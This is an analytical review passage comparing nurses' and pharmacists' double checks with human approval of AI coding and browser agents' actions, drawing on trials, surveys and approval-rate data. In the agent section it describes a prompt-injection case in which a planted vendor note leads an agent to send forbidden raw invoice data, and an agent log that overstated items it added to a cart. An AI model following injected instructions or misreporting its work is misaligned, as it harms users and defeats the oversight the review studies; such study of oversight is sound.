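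The nurses also rated their own checks highly. Although 90% thought that interruptions and poor lighting considerably raise the risk of errors, 87% were sure they checked well despite pressure and interruptions. Thirty per cent said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% said they sometimes did so themselves. Both figures can be accurate, since several nurses may have the same colleague in mind, but people also tend to notice shortcuts more easily in others than in themselves.

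People who oversee medication safety are less confident. Halligan and colleagues asked the medication safety officers at 123 English hospital trusts how closely checks followed policy, and 48 replied. Two of them (4%) chose "always", 29% "most of the time", 33% "some of the time" and 6% "rarely". The rest were unsure or left the question blank. Most of the officers did not reply, and they don't do the checks themselves, so the survey gives an informed outside opinion rather than a measurement.

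Armitage interviewed 40 people, 34 of whom talked at length about double checking. Most of those 34 thought that staff did it inconsistently. Armitage sorted the reasons they gave into four categories: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Later studies have added detail to each category, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

### Deference and trust

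A nurse who notices something odd may still sign if the other person is more senior, or may never ask for a check in the first place. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, junior nurses at a children's hospital in New Zealand hesitated to approach senior ones because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In an Australian study in the same review, new graduates were less likely to double check when they saw senior nurses skip it.

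Trust has a similar effect even between equals. Nurses in the Australian study were more likely to double check when they had less confidence in their colleague, which fits Conte and Jacobs's findings on reliable partners.

Deference might partly explain why early-career nurses gained nothing from working in pairs in Westbrook's 2026 trial, though the trial did not test this. In the Swiss survey, 90% of nurses said they could criticise a colleague who was inattentive during a check, which is some evidence against this explanation. But it is easier to claim this in an anonymous questionnaire than to criticise a ward sister during a check.

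If two people check at different times and in different places, the second might not know whose work they are checking and so would have no reason to defer to the first. Patient Safety Solutions, in its commentary on Armitage's study, doubts that this would work in most hospitals, because so few people are on duty that everyone would know who did the first check. It may work better in a pharmacy than on a ward.

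### Habit

When people repeat a task in the same setting, they give it less and less attention until they do it automatically. Halligan and colleagues count this among the likely reasons double checks fail. As a result, even a nurse who is not rushed or deferring to the first checker can look at the syringe and say yes without really reading it.

Habit is probably most harmful when the check needs thought. Pfeiffer distinguishes matching prepared drugs against a prescription, which needs attention but little critical thinking, from judging whether a calculation or the prescription itself is wrong. A tired or hurried nurse can easily turn the second task into the first by looking for a number on the label that matches the one on the pump. A nurse who did this at the Canadian centre would have gone straight to 28.8.

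Familiarity makes nurses skip steps too. The nurses in the Australian study often did not check the identity of patients they knew, and Dutch nurses were less likely to ask for a second check of a drug they gave often. But experience can also help nurses catch errors. A nurse who had given many four-day infusions would probably have found 28.8 mL an hour suspicious, but the nurse who set the pump had no experience to compare it with.

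Two thirds of the Swiss nurses said they were particularly vigilant when a medicine required a double check, because they assumed it must be dangerous. A hospital loses this warning if it requires the check for nearly everything. One of the English officers wanted a single nurse to check ready-made intravenous products, so that nurses would take independent checks of riskier drugs more seriously. This supports ISMP's case for a short list of medicines that require a double check.

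### Interruptions and missing colleagues

Some nurses know how to do an independent check and want to, but can't. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* summarises a 2012 survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, in which 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% staff shortages and high workload, and 65% the lack of a second nurse. Nearly a third said they followed the procedure better at night, when fewer people interrupted them.

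Calling a colleague over also interrupts her, as a third of the Swiss nurses complained. The colleague has to leave her own task, check a dose for a patient she may not know, and then remember where she was. If she was preparing a medicine herself, the interruption may cause her to make an error with it. She also has a reason to finish quickly, like the second nurse at the Canadian centre. One English officer thought short staffing had made the checks less detailed, so that nurses checked the items they were preparing but not the rate on the pump.

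Training did not fix this problem at a Malaysian hospital. Observers secretly watched nurses in its neonatal intensive care unit in 2005 and again a year later, after the hospital had given the nurses feedback, lectures, posters and a standard procedure. The share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers attributed the fall to the difficulty of finding a second nurse and nurses' reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. Other things may have changed during the year, but the training did not make up for them.

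Staff who took images of anaesthetised children at an American hospital did much better, raising their rate of two-person checks of infusion pump settings from zero to 90%. They added the check to the pause that the team already took before each procedure, when a second person was in the room anyway. They also recorded it in the electronic chart and shared the results every week. The checks caught four programming errors before the drugs reached the children, with almost no delays. Nobody counted the errors that both people missed, so the detection rate is unknown, but this is rare evidence that a second person sometimes catches the kind of error that killed the Canadian patient.

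Hospitals that count only signatures can't tell whether they have achieved anything like this. At an American rehabilitation unit, nurses documented 35% of the required double checks of insulin before a campaign that included co-signature stickers, and 72% about four weeks after the stickers arrived. This was an increase in documentation, and on the Sydney wards completed double checks were rarely independent.

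### Shared responsibility

If two people sign, each may feel only partly responsible. Of the Swiss nurses, 49% agreed that a double check shares responsibility. This doesn't mean they try less hard, since a nurse could share responsibility and still check carefully. But an English officer worried that each person relies more on the other's check than on their own. Experimenters have measured this effect, called social loafing, with varying results.

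The nurses did not agree about what the second person should look for. In the Swiss survey, 61% agreed that the primary purpose of the double check is to prevent errors in preparing the medicine, and 51% agreed that it is to detect prescribing errors. At least 12% must have agreed with both, although a check can have only one primary purpose. A nurse who thinks the check is mainly about the doctor's order may read the order closely but only glance at the syringe, trusting the colleague to have checked it. If the colleague is relying on that nurse to check the syringe, neither will have checked the dose.

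### Reassurance

The Swiss nurses were divided on the statement about purpose, but 95% agreed that it was reassuring to know that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that the value of the double check may be partly emotional. Every day these nurses handle drugs that can kill a patient with one wrong dose, and a second signature means they don't bear the responsibility alone. In the same survey, 87% said that the check brings a final moment of silence and concentration before they give the medicine, which may help even if the colleague contributes nothing.

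Halligan and colleagues treat this support as a hidden function of double checking, and point out that research links staff well-being to patient safety. It may also explain why so few nurses want fewer checks, even though many find them superficial. Hospitals that judge double checks only by the errors they prevent may remove a source of support without realizing it.

Reassurance is a poor guide to whether a check works, though. A colleague who glances at the syringe and agrees probably reassures a nurse about as much as one who recalculates the dose, and takes less time. A nurse who wants reassurance also has some reason to ask "this is right, isn't it?" instead of handing over the order without comment. Nobody has tested whether the nurses who most value reassurance are more likely to prime their colleagues in this way, but a hospital would benefit from knowing before it tries to enforce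 independence.

Nurses may not need a second signature to feel secure. Schwappach and colleagues describe an earlier study at a hospital that replaced double checks with single checks. The nurses strongly opposed the change beforehand, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and said they felt more confident checking alone and more accountable for the medicines they gave.

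## Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

A technician or a robot often fills the prescription, and a pharmacist later checks the finished product against the original prescription at another counter. There may be nobody nearby to tell her what the bottle contains. This division of work gives her some of the independence that nurses on the Sydney wards almost never had.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual final check in the United States. The pharmacist compares the pills in the bottle with a close-up reference picture of the drug on a screen, then accepts or rejects the bottle. This is a confirm-only check, because she inspects the product and does not fill the prescription again. That matters little with tablets, since the prescription names the drug and strength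 and she has nothing to calculate. It would matter more with a liquid medicine for the 12 kg child. If the label and the computer both gave 13.1 mL, only a pharmacist who worked out the dose from the child's weight would catch the error.

The reference picture also depends on what somebody typed into the computer. If a technician entered the wrong drug, the screen would show that drug and the pills would match it. The pharmacist would have to read the prescription itself to notice the error.

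The average American community pharmacy filled about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and pharmacists spend an estimated 30% to 48% of their time on verification, according to figures cited in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all of the filled prescriptions are correct, so checking them encourages the same habit of agreeing that nurses describe.

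### How many filling errors pharmacists catch

Cina, Gandhi and colleagues measured how often pharmacists caught filling errors in a working hospital pharmacy over seven months, and published the results in 2006. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarizes their figures in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*. Staff filled 140,755 doses and made errors in 5,075 (3.6%). Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these errors (79%) during routine verification. The other 1,059, or 0.75% of all doses, would have left the pharmacy.

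The check therefore cut the error rate by about four-fifths, a far larger effect than anyone has measured for double checks on a ward. The 79% may be slightly too high, because the researchers probably missed a few errors that the pharmacists also missed.

The researchers judged that 249 of the missed errors could have harmed a patient. Most of these were wrong drugs (36%), wrong strengths (35%) or wrong forms of the drug (21%), which a pharmacist should notice when comparing a product with a prescription.

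The evidence from community pharmacies is harder to interpret. A column in Pharmacy Times (2003), a trade magazine, describes a study in which pharmacists randomly checked 5,700 finished prescriptions awaiting pickup. They found errors in 4.2%, about half of them potentially important for the patient. In another study, pharmacists compared 15,600 prescription forms with their computer labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%. We can't calculate a detection rate from either figure because nobody knew how many errors the pharmacies had already corrected. If the first pharmacists had caught 79% of errors, as in the hospital, a fifth of the 5,700 prescriptions would have been wrong before the check. That is hard to believe, so either they caught a smaller share or the researchers counted more kinds of error.

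*Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates than traditional community* (2011) compared the mistakes found by staff with those found by patients, both at ordinary pharmacies and at telepharmacies, where a pharmacist supervises from another site. Staff found 553 mistakes and patients found 78 at the telepharmacies, compared with 887 and 125 at the ordinary pharmacies. Staff found 88% of the known mistakes in both groups, but this overstates their detection rate because patients don't notice everything. The pharmacist's own check accounted for 58% of the catches at the telepharmacies and 69% at the ordinary pharmacies. Pharmacists may see less from a distance, or technicians working without a pharmacist beside them may catch more of their own mistakes first.

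Some errors are hard for anyone to catch. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* covers 19,550 reported errors, of which pharmacy staff attributed 26% to similar packaging and 21% to similar names. A second pharmacist checking independently would see the same similar packaging or names that misled the first.

### Technicians as final checkers

If the final check is mostly matching, a hospital might not need a pharmacist to do it. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) describes a test of this at two hospitals in Los Angeles County, which had obtained permission from the state pharmacy board. The researchers first measured how accurately 29 pharmacists checked cassettes, which are trays of individually packaged doses. They then trained 41 technicians, three of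 them pharmacy interns, and certified 39 after a series of audits; the other two had resigned or moved to other work. As part of their daily work, the certified technicians then checked cassettes that other technicians had filled.

The technicians' accuracy was 99.89% and the pharmacists' was 99.52%. If accuracy means the share of doses that are right after the check, 11 doses in 10,000 were still wrong after a technician's check and 48 after a pharmacist's. The programme required at least 99.8% from a certified technician, which the pharmacists as a group would not have met.

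An accuracy rate is not a detection rate. If technicians had filled 99% of doses correctly, a checker who signed for every cassette without looking would score 99%. How many errors the checkers caught depends on how many there were to catch:

| Doses misfilled before the check | Share that pharmacists caught | Share that technicians caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 89% |
| 3.6%, as in Cina's hospital | 87% | 97% |

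In either case the technicians did better, but the comparison somewhat favoured them. They had just finished a training course and knew that auditors were following their work, whereas the pharmacists' figure was a baseline. The hospitals also wanted the programme to succeed. The study is good evidence that hospitals can train technicians to match doses at least as well as pharmacists usually do, and weaker evidence that technicians are better at it. *Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the pharmacy support workforce* cites a review of several studies that found that technicians and pharmacists were comparably accurate.

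Swain and Guttmann would have expected high dependence between two people with the same training, so the success of technicians checking technicians is slightly surprising. It may work because a finished dose carries a label, which a trained person can read to see whether the dose is the right one. Technicians don't check whether the doctor should have prescribed the drug, so a hospital that replaces pharmacists at the last step still needs a pharmacist to judge that earlier.

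### Where the 95% figure comes from

ISMP wrote in 2019 that numerous studies had shown independent double checks to detect up to 95% of errors. On that basis, it said, a hospital could reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The arithmetic is correct, since a check that misses 5% of errors leaves 5% of the original 10%. ISMP lists five studies in support, one of which supplies two separate results:

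| Study, as ISMP describes it | What the researchers examined | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues (1998) | Dispensing errors in a pharmacy, followed over time on control charts | 95% |
| Grasha and colleagues (2001) | Artificial errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders | 95% |
| Grasha and colleagues (2001) | 5,700 finished prescriptions awaiting pick-up | No detection rate |
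| Jensen and colleagues (2004) | Drug errors during anaesthesia | 58% |
| White and colleagues (2010) | Wrong-patient errors in simulated chemotherapy | 15% or 80%, depending on the checklist |
| Douglass and colleagues (2018) | Two planted errors in a simulated sepsis case | 33% and 100% |

The results range from 15% to 100%, so "up to 95%" reflects two high figures, and the calculation from 10% to 0.5% uses them as if they were typical. Both figures come from pharmacies, although ISMP also uses them to support checks by nurses. ISMP also misdescribes the third row. It says double checks identified "4.2% of errors", but according to Pharmacy Times, the pharmacists found errors in 4.2% of prescriptions.

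The Campbell result may have been calculated rather than measured. ISMP reports that the check reduced the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP Canada had published the same reduction in 2005, from 5% to 1 in 400, as a calculation. Pharmacy Times gives 5% as the average share of errors that a checker misses, and 5% of 5% is 0.25%. If ISMP's figure came from that multiplication, it depends on an assumption of independence. Campbell and colleagues may instead have counted the remaining errors and happened to find this rate.

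Two accounts of the Grasha result differ. ISMP describes an independent second check for planted errors and says its detection rate did not depend on workload or time on shift. Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002), an overview of Grasha's research, attributes the 95% detection rate to pharmacists who periodically checked their own work. Each new check found 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed, but pharmacists found fewer the longer they had been doing the same activity. The two accounts may describe different experiments. A 95% detection rate for self-checks would be odd, though, since ISMP says that people find other people's errors more easily than their own.

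In the same research, periodic self-checking reduced errors by only 21%. This is consistent with a 95% detection rate only if pharmacists rechecked about a fifth of their work, or if the 95% applies to unusually favourable conditions. In either case, the 21% is the more relevant figure for a hospital adopting the practice.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to what a hospital should expect:

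| Source of the detection rate | Errors the second check catches | What a 10% error rate falls to |
|---|---|---|
| ISMP's claim | 95% | 0.5% |
| Cina and colleagues, real filling errors in a hospital pharmacy | 79% | 2.1% |
| Westbrook's 2026 simulation, independent pairs of nurses | 34% | 6.6% |
| Patient Safety Solutions' estimate for double checks in general | About 30% | 7% |

Cina's study supports a large effect when a checker has both the product and the prescription, though its result would still leave four times as many errors as ISMP's 95% figure. Nothing in ISMP's list supports 95% for nurses checking doses at the bedside. ISMP's case for selective checks doesn't depend on that figure.

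### Checking with AI advice

Corey Lester's group at the University of Michigan has built software that identifies pills from photographs and tested how pharmacists use it. The software adds a check on a bottle that someone else has filled, whereas people approving an AI agent's actions judge what the AI itself proposes. In both cases, a person has to decide how far to rely on a machine that is usually right.

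Lester and colleagues ran their trial online with 30 American pharmacists in 2023. Each pharmacist compared 200 pictures of filled bottles with reference pictures and accepted or rejected each one, 100 alone and 100 with AI advice, in random order. Half of them saw four boxes that showed whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription, which Lester and colleagues call "black-box" advice. The other half also saw a chart of the software's confidence, built from 50 predictions for each picture.

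The software normally identifies more than 98% of pictures correctly, but the researchers chose pictures on which it often failed, so that the pharmacists would see enough bad advice. The researchers also put the wrong drug in 24 of every 100 bottles. The percentages below are the shares of decisions that were correct. For pharmacists working alone, there are only two figures, one for bottles with the wrong drug and one for bottles with the right drug.

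| Contents of the bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Alone | Black-box advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, advice to reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, advice to accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, advice to accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, advice to reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists working alone accepted nearly a fifth of the wrong drugs, even though their only task was to compare two pictures. Their 81% detection rate is close to the 79% that Cina found in a working pharmacy.

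Good advice helped a great deal. Across all 24 wrong drugs, pharmacists with black-box advice caught about 90%, and those who also saw the uncertainty caught 95%. The software alone flagged 22 of the 24, or 92%, so pharmacists with black-box advice did no better than it did. Some pharmacists overruled the software when it was right. If they had rejected every bottle that they or the software flagged, they would have caught about 98%, assuming their misses were independent of the software's, but they would also have rejected at least 16 of every 76 good bottles.

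### What wrong advice did

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the uncertainty protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is very thin. The 15 pharmacists in each group saw the same two bottles with such advice, so each group made only 30 decisions. Pharmacists got 25 right (83%) with the uncertainty chart and 23 right (77%) without it. Neither result differs clearly from the 81.2% that pharmacists got right alone.

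The effect of false alarms is much better established. Black-box advice to reject a good bottle lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 81.2% over 240 decisions. Some of that drop may come from the pictures rather than the advice. The researchers chose pictures that the software had gotten wrong, which may also confuse people, and pharmacists working alone saw a different set.

Pharmacists also took longest when the software wrongly rejected a good bottle. With black-box advice, they spent 9.3 seconds on such a bottle, compared with 6.3 seconds on a bad bottle that the software rightly rejected. With the uncertainty chart, the times were 7.6 and 5.4 seconds. Black-box advice never made pharmacists faster than they were alone, but advice with the uncertainty chart did, except when the software wrongly rejected a good bottle.

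The uncertainty chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general rather than better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more wrong drugs, but they also rejected about 6% of the correctly filled bottles that the software told them to accept, compared with less than 1% for the black-box group. This is probably a good trade for a pharmacy, since a needless rejection only leads to a second look.

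The speed advantage is less certain. Different pharmacists used the two versions, and the black-box group was about seven years older (43 against 36 on average), which could explain some of its slower decisions. Tsai and colleagues tracked the pharmacists' eyes by webcam in the same trial and found that those who saw the uncertainty spent longer looking at the original pictures, which is hard to reconcile with faster decisions. When pharmacists had the AI's advice, they directed 19% to 26% of their fixations at it, but they did not look at the filled bottle less often. They also looked longer at the pictures when the advice was wrong, so at least some of them were checking the advice rather than just following it.

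The trial can't show whether giving reasons helped, because both groups saw the four boxes. A true black-box version would have shown only "accept" or "reject".

### Trust, and deciding first

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) measured the same 30 pharmacists' trust in the software in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty trusted it more by the end (p = 0.04, though a two-sided test would give about 0.07). All of them learned after every bottle whether they had decided correctly. Pharmacists at work rarely find out, and then perhaps days later from an angry customer. They also see fewer AI errors and fewer wrong drugs than the volunteers did. With so little to warn them, they might rely on bad advice more than the volunteers did.

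The group then tested advice that arrives after the pharmacist has made a decision. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, had 50 pharmacists check 100 bottles with advice visible from the start, 100 without advice, and 100 where the software showed a message only if its result differed from their decision. The message asked them to confirm or change the decision. In this third condition, the pharmacist's first judgement is independent of the software.

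Kim and colleagues report trust rather than accuracy. Wrong advice changed a pharmacist's trust in the software by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and right advice changed it by about 3. They conclude that trust fell most when the software interrupted to challenge a pharmacist's correct decision to accept a bottle. But their results table lists only about 80 cases in each condition where the software wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, when the design should have produced 800. It also lists about 800 cases where the software accepted a wrong drug, when there should have been at most 250. The two labels appear to be swapped. If so, trust fell most after the software advised accepting a wrong drug.

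If so, the same table shows something rarely measured, which is how far two checkers tend to miss the same errors when neither can influence the other. Before the software gave any advice, pharmacists had accepted 24% of the wrong drugs that it also accepted (22 of 90), but only 9% of those it caught (95 of 1,045). Look-alike pills probably explain the difference, since 93% of the software's mistakes involved two drugs of the same colour and shape.

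Kim and colleagues don't report how often pharmacists changed wrong decisions, or right ones, after the software objected. They cite studies of doctors and of veterinary radiologists that found conflicting results on whether people decide better when they get advice before or after forming their own judgement.

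## How people approve AI agents' actions

Unlike the pharmacists in the Michigan trials, people who approve an AI agent's actions often get their description of each action from the agent that proposed it. Similarly, a primed nurse gets her description of a syringe's contents from the colleague who filled it.

### What the approver sees

With manual approval, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Manual approval was the default on all plans until August 2026, when Anthropic made automatic checking by software the default for new sessions on several of them. The approval prompt shows the command or change, often with the agent's one-line description, and the user allows or refuses it. Two similar tools, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, also let users give permission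 for a whole session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that operate a web browser. The interface shows the user a plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The user has to approve any irreversible action.

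Most of these elements have a rough counterpart at the bedside. The command is like the filled syringe because it is what will take effect, but it can be harder to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The researchers link 31 of the 290 reports they examined to prompts that told users too little, and 80 to actions that ran without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off.

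The agent's description is like "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" In both cases, the party whose work is being checked tells the checker what to expect. In one Magentic-UI session, the agent's log listed three items added to an online food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two.

An agent may also give reasons why its action is safe, which a nurse asking for a check seldom does. Anthropic's engineers built software to approve actions in place of the user, and they worried that such reasons could mislead it. They therefore give it only the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, and remove the agent's own messages and the results of its earlier commands. This is roughly what ISMP wants a second nurse to have, the original order and the finished product. When the engineers left the rest in, the software did worse on a test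 set of real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. The comparison tested software, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

The allow button corresponds to the second checker's signature. Permission for a whole session has no counterpart on a ward, where it would mean signing for the next fifty doses in advance. The user's request corresponds to the doctor's order, but the prompt often leaves it out. The approver usually wrote the request and can scroll back to it, but a simple prompt doesn't show it next to the command.

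### What approval rates can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and 62% had at some point switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

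People approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an earlier Anthropic report, describes a gradual rise in fully automatic approval among people who had signed up since September 2025. Anthropic took this as a sign of growing trust, but noted that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

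A 97% approval rate does not show that people check badly. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts and refuses 30. If exactly those 30 commands were wrong, his checking was perfect. If 200 were wrong, he caught at most 15% of them. If only five were wrong, he may have caught all of them or none, since people also refuse commands because they have changed their minds. To judge how well people check, we need the share of wrong proposals that they approve, and we can't calculate it from the records unless somebody works out which proposals were wrong. The accuracy rates of pharmacy technicians had the same weakness.

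Anthropic interprets the contrast between plans and commands as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but users can also reject a good plan because they prefer a different one. Once they have accepted a plan, they have less to object to in each command that follows.

Anthropic came closer to measuring a detection rate by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions and leave out harmful actions that users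 refused, so they aren't detection rates.

### One dangerous command in a session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

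Nurses working alone in Westbrook's 2026 trial found 66% of planted errors, but the gap between that result and Anthropic's probably reflects the experiments as much as the people. Anthropic's testers had no code of their own at risk and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do damage. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands they refused, or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the people who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, habit explains less of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change.

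Its automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The overlap shows how far a person and a machine miss the same things when neither sees the other's verdict:

| | Commands | Refused by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocked the command | 937 | 137 (15%) |
| Software allowed the command | 116 | 6 (5%) |

Testers were about a third as likely to catch a command that the software had missed, presumably because some commands looked harmless to both. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone.

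### When the prompt shows more

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps approvers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection) that lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to how the agent made it and to what the user had forbidden.

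Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them wrong. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Wrong actions refused | Right actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
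| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with the simplest prompt missed more than half of the wrong actions, partly because the prompt did not show the user's restrictions. They were like a nurse checking a syringe without the order. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from linking the steps is uncertain, with a plausible range after adjustment from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 more. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people missed 7 out of 30 with either of the last two prompts.

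Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved a quarter of the wrong actions. The experiment should have made them suspicious, because someone who has already seen a few bad requests in a dozen expects another. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to normal use and probably explains much of the gap between 45% and 13.6%. Simulated-ward studies have the same problem, since planted errors can make participants more suspicious than usual.

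### Checking the agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether answers an agent had found on the web were correct. Participants saw the agent's work summarised in one of three ways, and could always open the full record. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers used different tasks for each display, so some of the difference may come from the tasks, and they collected only 23 judgements of wrong answers per display.

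Several people who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A careful confirm-only nurse might describe the arithmetic from 21 kilos to 13.1 mL the same way. The display that most emphasised the process also had the worst result.

In a third study, again with 12 people, the researchers tested an improved version of the requirements display. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original interface were. Clearer summaries can reassure people without helping them find more mistakes, much as a second signature reassures nurses.

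*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants corrected 28 of the 71 defects (39%). They corrected 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

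Few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory check:

- In 40 cases, the participant examined a risk connected to the task's requirements.
- In 35, this produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised what the evidence meant.

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, provided she had worked out from the requirements that the balance should be zero, which is a small-scale re-derivation. Many people instead reran an existing example or asked the same agent to check its code. Like asking the first nurse whether she is sure, these are not independent checks.

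Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers do something similar at work, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. They have good reason to look for shortcuts because reading somebody else's code is slow. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

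A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one where the agent had plainly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is tentative. If the result holds up, deliberately altered proposals would have to be frequent to keep approvers watchful.

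### Review when output doubles

Laboratory studies give people a few items and time to look at them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how review changed at a software company as the volume of work grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests with the help of AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

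| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Across the company, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, by these figures, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

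He and colleagues take two results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. The researchers warn that their measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures also miss defects that nobody has noticed, and the hospitals that counted only reported errors after dropping double checks had the same problem. An approval without comments is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say.

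The company is not typical, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had a public target. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to acceptance, which suggests that reviewers did not approve all of them without scrutiny.

According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public software projects had no recorded review, and other agents did all the recorded reviewing on many of the rest. By the study's counts, a person left a recorded review on 5,350, or 16%. Maintainers may have read other pull requests without recording a review.

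### Where the comparison with nursing fails

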